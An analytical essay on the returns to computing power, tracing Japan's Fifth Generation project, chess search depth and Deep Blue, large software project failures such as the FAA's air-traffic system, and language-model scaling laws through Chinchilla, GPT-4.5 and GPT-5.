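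A logical inference is one step in applying a rule. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of instructions, and the computer looks for conclusions that follow from them. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The planners hoped to use the same procedure, with far more rules and far greater speed, for tasks such as understanding language and giving expert advice.

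MITI and the Japanese computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. MITI's budget was about 8 billion yen for the first three years, 22 billion for the next four and 25 billion for the last four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much on capex every four and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

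### What ICOT delivered

ICOT built five models of its parallel inference machine, including one with 512 processors and another with 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), the American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe put the measured speed at 150 million inferences per second, which was within the planned range.

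The engineers began with Prolog, a programming language that tries one rule and, if that leads to a dead end, goes back and tries another. Prolog had no built-in way to express processes running at the same time, so ICOT designed a new language, KL1. A KL1 program checks a condition at the start of each rule, commits to the first rule whose condition holds and never goes back to the others. This suited parallel machines, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, argues that the switch to KL1 probably reduced the project's influence.

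The machines did run some impressive programs. Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994) describes an ICOT theorem prover that sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in quasigroup theory, a branch of algebra. Another program used the penal code and past cases to predict the possible judgments in a criminal case. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster in parallel than on a single processor. But Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that the applications were only demonstrations and that nobody used them regularly.

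### Why few people adopted it

A committee that MITI appointed praised the research but concluded that the results were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Feigenbaum and Shrobe say the manufacturers became disenchanted because there was no stream of applications that customers found effective, and because ICOT had relied on a language outside the mainstream. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) attributes the failure to the companies' refusal to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

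In August 1992 ICOT began giving its software away, starting with 77 programs. People at 2,200 sites in 45 countries eventually downloaded 12,000 files, but many of the large programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. The institute therefore spent two more years on KLIC, a system for running KL1 on ordinary computers.

KLIC also showed how quickly ordinary hardware had caught up. Its single-processor version reached 3.7 million inferences per second on a workstation from the American company DEC. Kahaner's figures imply about 0.2 million for one processor in ICOT's parallel machine. The comparison favors the workstation, which had no other processors to coordinate with. Even so, if about 40 such workstations could have shared the work perfectly, they would have matched the 150 million that Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported.

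These programs were probably limited more by missing knowledge than by speed. A legal program that draws inferences 100 times faster can still use only the rules and cases that someone has written down for it. Uchida reports that the legal work needed much more help from lawyers, that arranging this help was harder than working with biologists, and that the ultimate goal was still very far away.

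### The case for a partial success

Several researchers who took part in or evaluated the project judged it more favourably. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits it with results in parallel computing, with training a generation of Japanese researchers and with prompting similar programmes abroad. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks its main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research, since European companies and universities had previously had little contact. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed ICOT's technical claims but called them "as yet unproven in the eyes of the world outside Japan".

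The verdict also depends on which goal the project is judged against. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, describes the original plan as "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, was by then saying that its main goal was parallel processing, not language comprehension. ICOT did well by that narrower standard. The evaluators' praise should be discounted somewhat for sympathy, because Clark had helped invent one of the languages that ICOT drew on, and Overbeek writes in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that he had admired the project for years. But their case is mostly about research and training, and it is consistent with the fact that hardly anyone used the software.

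### The American response

In the United States, DARPA spent about $1 billion on its own programme, Strategic Computing, from 1983 to 1993, partly in response to Japan. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), lists the programme's intended products as an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. DARPA also funded faster chips and new computer designs.

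The programme did not achieve machine intelligence. Another review of the same history, *ARPA and SCI*, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The Good Science Project examined the programme's computer purchases and found that most of the money went on machines that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years. It hesitates to call this a mistake, because an agency that funds research at the frontier should expect some dead ends.

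Neither programme is a clean test of whether more computing is enough, because both changed the hardware and software together and had far less computing power than a modern phone. A follower of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" could also argue that ICOT failed because it depended on knowledge that people had written down by hand. The Japanese case does show that engineers can meet an ambitious target for computing speed without producing software that people want.

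### How a chess program uses speed

Chess programmers had a method that could use extra speed. A program considers each of its legal moves, then each of the opponent's replies, and so on, forming a branching structure called a game tree. One move by one player is a ply. At a chosen depth, the program stops and scores each position on factors such as material and king safety. It then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest.

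A typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking 8 plies ahead would mean scoring 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. For example, the program may have already found a move that guarantees an even game. If it then finds that a second move would lose a rook to one of the opponent's replies, it can reject that move without checking the other replies, because they could only make the move worse.

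Pruning never changes the score of the best move. If the program always tries the strongest move first, the number of positions falls to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. With that ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by an average of about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. Without pruning, a program that searched 3 million positions could look only about 4 plies ahead.

### Rating points per ply

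Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much searching deeper improved a machine's play. He and his colleague Joe Condon had built Belle, a chess machine whose special circuits examined about 160,000 positions per second. In the early 1980s, Thompson ran matches between versions of Belle that differed only in how deeply they searched. Because only the amount of computing changed, the matches could test the fixed-method claim.

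The versions' ratings rose from about 1,235 at 4 plies to about 2,330 at 9, an average of nearly 220 points per ply. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. The gains shrank from more than 300 points for the first extra ply to about 120 for the last. These gains probably overstate the improvement against human opponents, since a program that sees one ply further than an otherwise identical program can exploit what the other misses.

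If each ply adds g points and multiplies the number of positions by b, then raising the rating by R points multiplies the positions by

b^(R/g)

With g = 200 and b = 6, a gain of 200 points requires searching 6 times as many positions, 400 points requires 36 times as many, and 1,000 points requires 7,776 times as many. A steady rise in rating therefore needs exponential growth in computing, or even faster growth if the gain per ply is shrinking. Chess programmers could count on steady progress from hardware only because chips were improving exponentially.

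### Deep Blue

IBM pushed this approach furthest with Deep Blue, which lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips. Its designers Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match.

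That is nearly 800 times Belle's speed, enough to search about 3.7 plies deeper if each extra ply takes 6 times the computation. Belle was rated about 2,250. At 120 to 200 points per ply, the extra speed would put Deep Blue between about 2,700 and 3,000, and Kasparov's rating of around 2,800 falls within that range. The agreement is encouraging but rough, because the two ratings come from different systems and six games are too few to measure a player's strength precisely.

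Deep Blue's designers also gave it rules for searching forcing lines more deeply and a scoring function with about 8,000 features. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Between the two matches, the team improved the scoring function and added chips, so nobody can attribute the victory to hardware alone.

### Hardware against method

Katja Grace tried to separate the contributions of better hardware and better algorithms in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers board games along with fields such as factoring large numbers and physics simulation. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. Her evidence was noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain. Across the six fields, she estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

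Running newer programs on weak machines is a more direct test. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its opponents were far weaker than Kasparov, but it examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, less than a six-thousandth of Deep Blue's average. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, would match Deep Blue's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. He also estimated that better methods had cut the computing needed for that level of play to about a hundredth.

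These results don't show that hardware mattered little, because developing the software also took computing power. Stockfish's developers test small changes by having versions of the program play enormous numbers of games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have afforded in 1994. A program can run on an old machine even though nobody could have developed it with old machines. Any division into "half hardware, half software" is therefore somewhat artificial.

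### Predictable gains and narrow ones

Chess programmers could predict how much their programs would gain from more computing because they already had a method that found better moves by examining more positions, and a rating that measured the improvement. ICOT had nothing comparable for giving legal advice or understanding language. The success of its theorem prover fits this explanation because proving a theorem, like choosing a chess move, is a search whose results a computer can check.

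The gains in computer chess did not carry over to other tasks. Deep Blue could not have played draughts or read a contract, and 1,000 times as many chips would not have changed that. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was more general, since the same learning method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

Defenders of scaling object that language models are different, because a larger model trained on more text tends to improve at translation, programming and answering questions all at once. Chess therefore cannot show that the gains from enlarging language models will be narrow. The difference probably comes from what the systems learn from. People write about almost everything they do, so a model that gets better at predicting text has to get better at many subjects, whereas a chess program that examines more positions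 learns only which move to play. If so, language models owe their breadth to their data and training task, and extra computing improves performance only on what those cover.

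## Large conventional software projects: why more money has not made them dependable

The complaint that money does not buy dependable software is older than the AI boom, and people still make it about ordinary programs such as payroll, ticketing and tax systems. Robert Charette, a risk consultant who has written about failed computing projects for IEEE Spectrum since 2005, repeated it in November 2025 in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing*. By his figures, annual world spending on information technology rose from $1.7 trillion in 2005 to $5.6 trillion, in constant 2025 dollars, while the success rate of software projects did not markedly improve. He added that in the United States in 2022, software that broke down in use cost $1.81 trillion and failed development projects cost another $260 billion. Nielsen (2025) quotes these figures in *How IT Managers Fail Software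 Projects* and is reminded of computers that somehow got slower even though all their components got faster. Lanier made the same complaint in 2000.

The amount of working software can grow even if the success rate stays flat. If companies start 300 projects instead of 100, and 35% succeed both times, the number of successes rises from 35 to 105. Charette's figures therefore suggest that extra spending has not made the average project more likely to succeed, but they don't show that it bought nothing. World totals for IT spending also tend to include phones, network services and data centres, so only a fraction of the $5.6 trillion paid for writing software.

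### Where the failure costs come from

Both American costs come from *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022), a report by the Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry group that develops standards for measuring software. CISQ based both on its 2020 estimates and did not measure either one in 2022. It added 15% for inflation to its $1.56 trillion estimate for breakdowns in use, which gives about $1.8 trillion. It assumed that its other costs had not changed, so the $260 billion is the 2020 figure.

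CISQ had calculated that earlier figure as follows:

$1.6 trillion × 25% × 65% = $260 billion

CISQ multiplied estimated American IT spending ($1.6 trillion) by the share that went on development (25%) and the share of projects that the Standish Group, a consultancy, classed as failed or "challenged" (65%), which gives $260 billion. "Challenged" roughly means late, over budget or disappointing. This method counts every dollar spent on those projects as lost, even when a working system arrived six months late. Standish found that companies cancelled only 19% of projects. If cancelled projects cost as much as others on average, they account for $76 billion. The true sum may be higher, since large projects are probably cancelled more often.

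The estimate for breakdowns in use is much weaker, and CISQ admits that it has little real data behind it. One input came from Tricentis, a company that sells testing tools, which counted 606 software failures in 2017 and added up the assets they affected, a total of $1.7 trillion. CISQ treats that total as a loss, but a bank whose website is down for an hour has not lost its assets. CISQ also argued in 2022 that its own total was probably too low, because the American share of world cybercrime alone would be about $1.44 trillion. Two years earlier it had acknowledged that other studies put the cost of cybercrime in the United States at only $100 billion to $200 billion.

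The report's sponsors, Synopsys and Undo, sell tools for finding software faults, which is a further reason for caution. CISQ's total rose 16%, from $2.08 trillion in 2020 to $2.41 trillion in 2022, and about three-quarters of that rise came from adjusting for inflation. Yet Wright (2023) reported in *The $2t cost of poor software quality* that the overall cost had nearly doubled in two years. Software failures are expensive, but nobody knows whether they cost Americans hundreds of billions of dollars a year or trillions.

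### The air-traffic-control replacement

Charette's *Why Software Fails* (IEEE Spectrum, 2005) gives as one example the Federal Aviation Administration's failed attempt to replace the system that American air-traffic controllers used. The FAA began looking into a replacement in 1981 and gave up in 1994. By then it had spent more than $2.6 billion, the predicted cost had tripled, and delivery had slipped by several years.

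In 1988 IBM won the contract to build the centrepiece, the Advanced Automation System. The FAA wanted new consoles and software, first in the centres that guide aircraft between airports, then in approach control and control towers. Later versions were to predict conflicts between flights and suggest ways to avoid them. Controllers cannot stop work while a computer restarts, so the specification allowed the most critical functions only about three seconds of downtime a year.

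The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FAA had underestimated the technical difficulty, supervised its contractor poorly and failed to control the requirements. Controllers tracked each flight on a paper strip, which they marked by hand and moved around a rack. IBM's programmers had to reproduce this on a screen, and the FAA kept asking for changes. The agency also dropped most of a plan to merge around 200 control facilities into about two dozen, which changed what the software had to do. Each change meant rewriting and retesting code that other parts depended on.

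The limit of three seconds a year was hard to meet and even harder to verify. Suppose that each failure lasts 30 seconds, so the system can fail only once every ten years on average. If failures happen at random, a system with that failure rate has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of running for 30 years without one. Engineers would therefore need about 30 years of faultless running to be 95% confident that the system met the limit. Running it in 20 centres at once would cut the wait to 18 months, but the FAA would have to install the system in those centres before knowing whether it met the limit.

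In the 1980s, as an early step in the same modernisation plan, the FAA replaced the old mainframes in its main centres with faster IBM machines. The replacement went well, and the new machines could handle more traffic, but they ran the same software that controllers had used before. Chips also kept improving throughout the project. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about ninetyfold between 1981 and 1994. More speed would have made some response-time targets easier to meet, but it would not have settled how an electronic flight strip should behave or which facilities would merge.

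The FAA salvaged some of IBM's work for new consoles, which it finished installing in 2000. It replaced the old central software in 2015, again several years late. So dependable software for this job was possible, but the agency took more than three decades to get it.

### Essential and accidental complexity

In his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known explanation of why better tools don't make software easy to build. He distinguished accidental difficulties, which come from tools such as slow machines and awkward programming languages, from essential difficulties, which belong to the task itself. For example, someone has to decide exactly when one air traffic controller may hand an aircraft over to another and what happens if the second controller doesn't respond, and those decisions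 take as much thought in any programming language.

Brooks predicted that no single development would by itself make programmers ten times as productive, or software ten times as reliable or simple, within a decade. His reasoning is easy to put into a formula. If accidental difficulties take up a share a of the work, and a new tool makes that part s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

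1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If accidental difficulties make up half the work, even a tool that handled them instantly would only double the speed of the job. A tenfold gain is possible only if they make up at least 90% of the work, and Brooks believed that earlier inventions had already removed most of them. He also thought that programmers would still spend most of their day thinking even if their machines became ten times faster.

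In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks suggested allowing a third of a project's schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. On that schedule, a company that could write code instantly would shorten the project by only a sixth.

Testing takes so long partly because components affect one another. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 components in 4,950. A program with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion combinations, and a computer 1,000 times faster could test every combination in the same time only if the program had no more than about ten extra settings. Someone must also know the correct result of each test. Hiring more people also adds work, because they need training and everyone then has more colleagues to consult. Brooks famously observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

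Brooks did not measure this division, and he may have classed too much of the work as essential. Faster machines made it practical to use languages that manage memory automatically and to run thousands of tests after every small change. Both have prevented errors that many programmers in 1986 would have accepted as part of the job. Brooks noted that most observers credited high-level languages, which use more computing power to save human effort, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. So faster hardware helps conventional software, but mostly when someone designs tools that exploit it.

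Other writers blame management. O'Reilly's *Why Projects Fail*, a chapter from Watts Humphrey's book *Winning with Software*, holds that technical problems are rarely decisive. Charette likewise lists unrealistic goals and unmanaged risks among the usual causes, and considers most failures avoidable. This is more optimistic than Brooks's view that the difficulty is inherent in the task, since a company can replace bad managers. The two explanations overlap considerably in the FAA's case, where managers failed at the essential work of deciding what to build.

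### How often projects fail

It is hard to establish how badly software projects go in general. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, most papers asserting a "software crisis" cite a single source, the Standish Group's 1994 *Chaos Report*, which put the average cost overrun at 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken argue in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that this number is doubtful. Slides from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where they worked, put the overrun in most other studies at about 30% to 40%. Standish did not document how it selected its projects, and may have asked companies for ones that had gone wrong. According to the slides, it also confused overrun with final cost. A $1 million project that overruns by 189% costs $2.89 million, whereas one that costs 189% of its budget costs $1.89 million, an overrun of 89%.

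Standish's success rates also depend on how managers forecast, because they measure whether a project met its forecasts of cost, time and functions. A manager who doubles every estimate will nearly always succeed, while one whose estimates are right on average will often fail. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, and the resulting figures did not reflect how the projects had gone. Since nobody knows how much each company pads its estimates, the average of their success rates means very little. This also weakens any claim that success rates have stayed flat for 20 years, to the extent that it relies on such figures.

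An average can also give a poor idea of the typical project. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 projects for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. The average for the other five-sixths must then have been

(27% − 200%/6) / (5/6) ≈ −8%

Most projects, taken together, came in slightly under budget, and a minority with very large overruns produced the whole of the average overrun. Baytech Consulting, a software contractor, cites later research in which about 18% of large IT projects overran by more than 50%, and those projects overran by 447% on average. Padding in the original budgets distorts these figures too, but the pattern is plausible, because one mistaken requirement in a system with many connected parts can force changes almost everywhere, as the FAA discovered.

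Collections of failures, including Charette's, are even less representative. MetaFilter's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures* quotes IEEE Spectrum's writers, who acknowledged that they had handpicked the most interesting cases for their 2015 collection and that nobody had a comprehensive database. They thought it impossible to say whether failures had become more frequent, although the consequences seemed to be getting worse.

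Nobody keeps a record of successful software projects. CISQ estimates that the world has about 1.66 trillion lines of code and adds about 100 billion more each year. People use much of it to transfer money, book flights and make phone calls without checking the results, so it is usable software. Brooks recommended buying existing programs wherever possible, because many customers can share the cost of writing and testing them. A large custom system is much harder to make dependable, because only one customer pays for it and no earlier users have found its faults.

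### Specifying and checking learned systems

Machine learning removes some of the work that Brooks considered essential. Nobody has to write out the rules for recognising speech or translating a sentence, because the system learns them from examples. A language model can also fill in requirements that its user forgot to mention, since it has learned from many descriptions of how people do things. But it could not have learned the FAA's requirements from any text while the FAA was still changing them. Developers of learned systems must still choose the examples, rewards and tests, which is another form of specification.

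Neural networks may make software harder to check. An engineer can read the part of a conventional program that handles a particular rule, but a neural network has no such part, so developers depend mainly on testing its behaviour. The calculation about 30 years of faultless running applies equally to hand-written and machine-learned software. Charette expects AI coding tools to make little difference to large projects because they cannot control organisational politics, but he offers no measurements to support this.

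These projects are weak evidence about the returns to compute, because most of the money went on staff and contracts. CISQ used job counts and salaries to estimate American IT wages at about $1.2 trillion in 2020, compared with its figure of $1.6 trillion for all IT spending. The projects are more relevant to the whole-budget claim, that enough money for people as well as chips will produce general intelligence. If large budgets for skilled staff do not reliably produce an air-traffic-control system, it is reasonable to doubt that they will produce scientific discoveries on schedule. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to research laboratories, which can try many ideas and keep the few that work, whereas the FAA needed one particular system to work in every control centre.

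## Language models: what ten times more compute buys

Language models show the effect of extra computing more clearly than large software projects do, because researchers have trained hundreds of models with nearly the same method and different amounts of compute. The results follow a formula more closely than the ratings of Ken Thompson's chess machines did. But the formula predicts how well a model guesses text, and the spending is meant to produce something more useful.

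### The first scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

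In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how loss falls as models grow. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all present language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When nothing else was in short supply, loss was proportional to N^−0.076 for a model with N parameters, to D^−0.095 for D tokens of training text, and to C^−0.050 for an amount of compute C spent in the best way. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered within wide limits, which suggested that a company could improve a model just by making everything larger.

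They also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. The industry followed this advice fairly closely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla and the revised formula

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it as training proceeds, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule no matter how much text a model would see, so the losses they recorded for short runs were too high. Most of the Kaplan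 team's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about as much compute as Gopher's, but Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The gain came almost entirely from dividing the compute better between model size and training data, so even pure scaling depends on research into how to use the compute.

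Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Spending can reduce only these two terms, which together are called the reducible loss.

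The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, showed that these values were mistaken. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The formula fitted those results badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. Its stated error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for publication had also made the fit worse.

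### A tenfold increase, worked through

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model must learn from less text. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction would no longer help, which calculus puts at the point where

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^−γ, where

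γ = αβ / (α + β)

Hoffmann's unrounded exponents were 0.3392 and 0.2849, which give γ ≈ 0.155. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, cutting it by about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or nearly 90, times the compute. With the revised values, the loss falls somewhat faster as compute grows.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
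| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Reducible loss left after 100 times the compute | 49% | 44% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has both exponents at about 0.353, which gives γ ≈ 0.176 and supports the revised column. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that when the two exponents are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with compute. Ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and as much text.

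At Chinchilla's size, the revised formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total loss by slightly under 3%, to about 1.92. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%.

These numbers are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve-fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones. The formula matched the smaller runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two groups widened. This matters because companies want to predict runs far larger than any they have tried.

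### Why lower loss is not the same as skill

Loss is a poor measure of skill, so a 3% cut in loss for ten times the money may be a better return than it sounds. Loss averages over every token, including commas, while a proof's correctness may depend on a few tokens in the middle.

Suppose a long task has 50 steps, and one uncorrected mistake in any of them spoils the result. If a model improves from 80% to 90% accuracy per step, its success rate on the whole task rises from practically zero to 0.5%, which is too small a gain to notice. If it improves from 95% to 99%, the success rate rises from 8% to 61%. Loss can fall smoothly through both stages, so a developer who watches only the loss cannot tell which stage the model has reached.

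Chinchilla's results were uneven in ways the formula did not predict. It predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a large test collection, including the mathematical part. On MMLU it did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Some of these tests are so short that chance could explain a difference of that size. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%, but it was about as likely as Gopher to produce toxic text.

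*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects its product to answer millions of questions will often train a smaller model on far more text than this rule recommends, because each answer then costs less.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the most famous test of pure scaling. The training run was too large for one cluster, so OpenAI spread it over several. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, described the aim as "another 10x jump". Lockwood also reports that GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input tokens and 10 times as much for output tokens.

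GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI itself judged the model worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it was the first numbered GPT model to need less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so such comparisons rest on outside estimates.

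A common scale helps to judge the two releases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, rising along an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where the two are equal. The paper estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The combined scale also avoids a problem with single benchmarks, which can't measure improvement once most models score near 0% or near 100%.

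| Model | Released | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

OpenAI used perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute to train a model that was weaker than o1, a reasoning model it had already released. Customers had little reason to pay 15 times as much for the new model. This can be read as a failure of scaling, and people who already thought larger models had reached their limit could reasonably feel vindicated.

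On the other reading, scaling worked as predicted and OpenAI found something better to spend its money on. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. Ho's estimates also fit this reading, with an average gain of 0.39 units from ten times the training compute and a gain of 0.49 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend held, although some of GPT-4.5's gain presumably came from two years of better methods, so the extra compute may have contributed slightly less than the average.

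The better use was post-training, the work developers do on a model after pre-training, and especially the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training budget adds $400 million and tripling the post-training budget adds only $4 million, yet from about September 2024 the smaller increase was at least as useful. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training raised GPT-4o's estimated capability by 0.88 units, compared with the 0.49 units between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

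OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks to do this on such a large model while competitors were catching up. Post-training was also only temporarily cheap to scale up. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the pre-training budget to all of it in eight months, after which tripling it would be expensive too. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

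The second reading has better evidence, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to the sceptic. Enlarging a model with the old method produced roughly the gain that the trend predicted, at a price few customers would pay. A change of method then produced a bigger gain for less money. That counts against the fixed-method claim but not against the whole-budget claim. Treating GPT-5 as proof that progress had ended was also a mistake. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* complained at the time that Washington was rapidly deciding the model had failed, even though it led its class.

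### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They estimated the gain from compute alone by comparing models within three Llama families. Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family should be due to compute. Ho and colleagues attributed any further gain in the leading models to better methods.

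Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have contributed about 0.30, slightly more than half. This is equivalent to a sixfold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. That figure is extremely uncertain. The estimated reduction is four- or fivefold a year for two of the Llama families and twentyfold for the third, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean that methods contributed nothing, to 50.

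Methods seem to account for a larger share of the gains in the most recent part of the period. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On Ho's average figures, tripling the compute adds 0.18 units. Since o3 scored 0.91 above GPT-4, training compute explains about a fifth of the difference. The rest includes the effect of the test-time compute that reasoning models use, so not all of it comes from better methods.

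*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates progress at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, much higher than an older, widely used estimate of about three times a year for 2012 to 2023. But the MIRI figure includes post-training and measures catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Later models are also more likely to have seen the benchmark questions, or very similar ones, during training.

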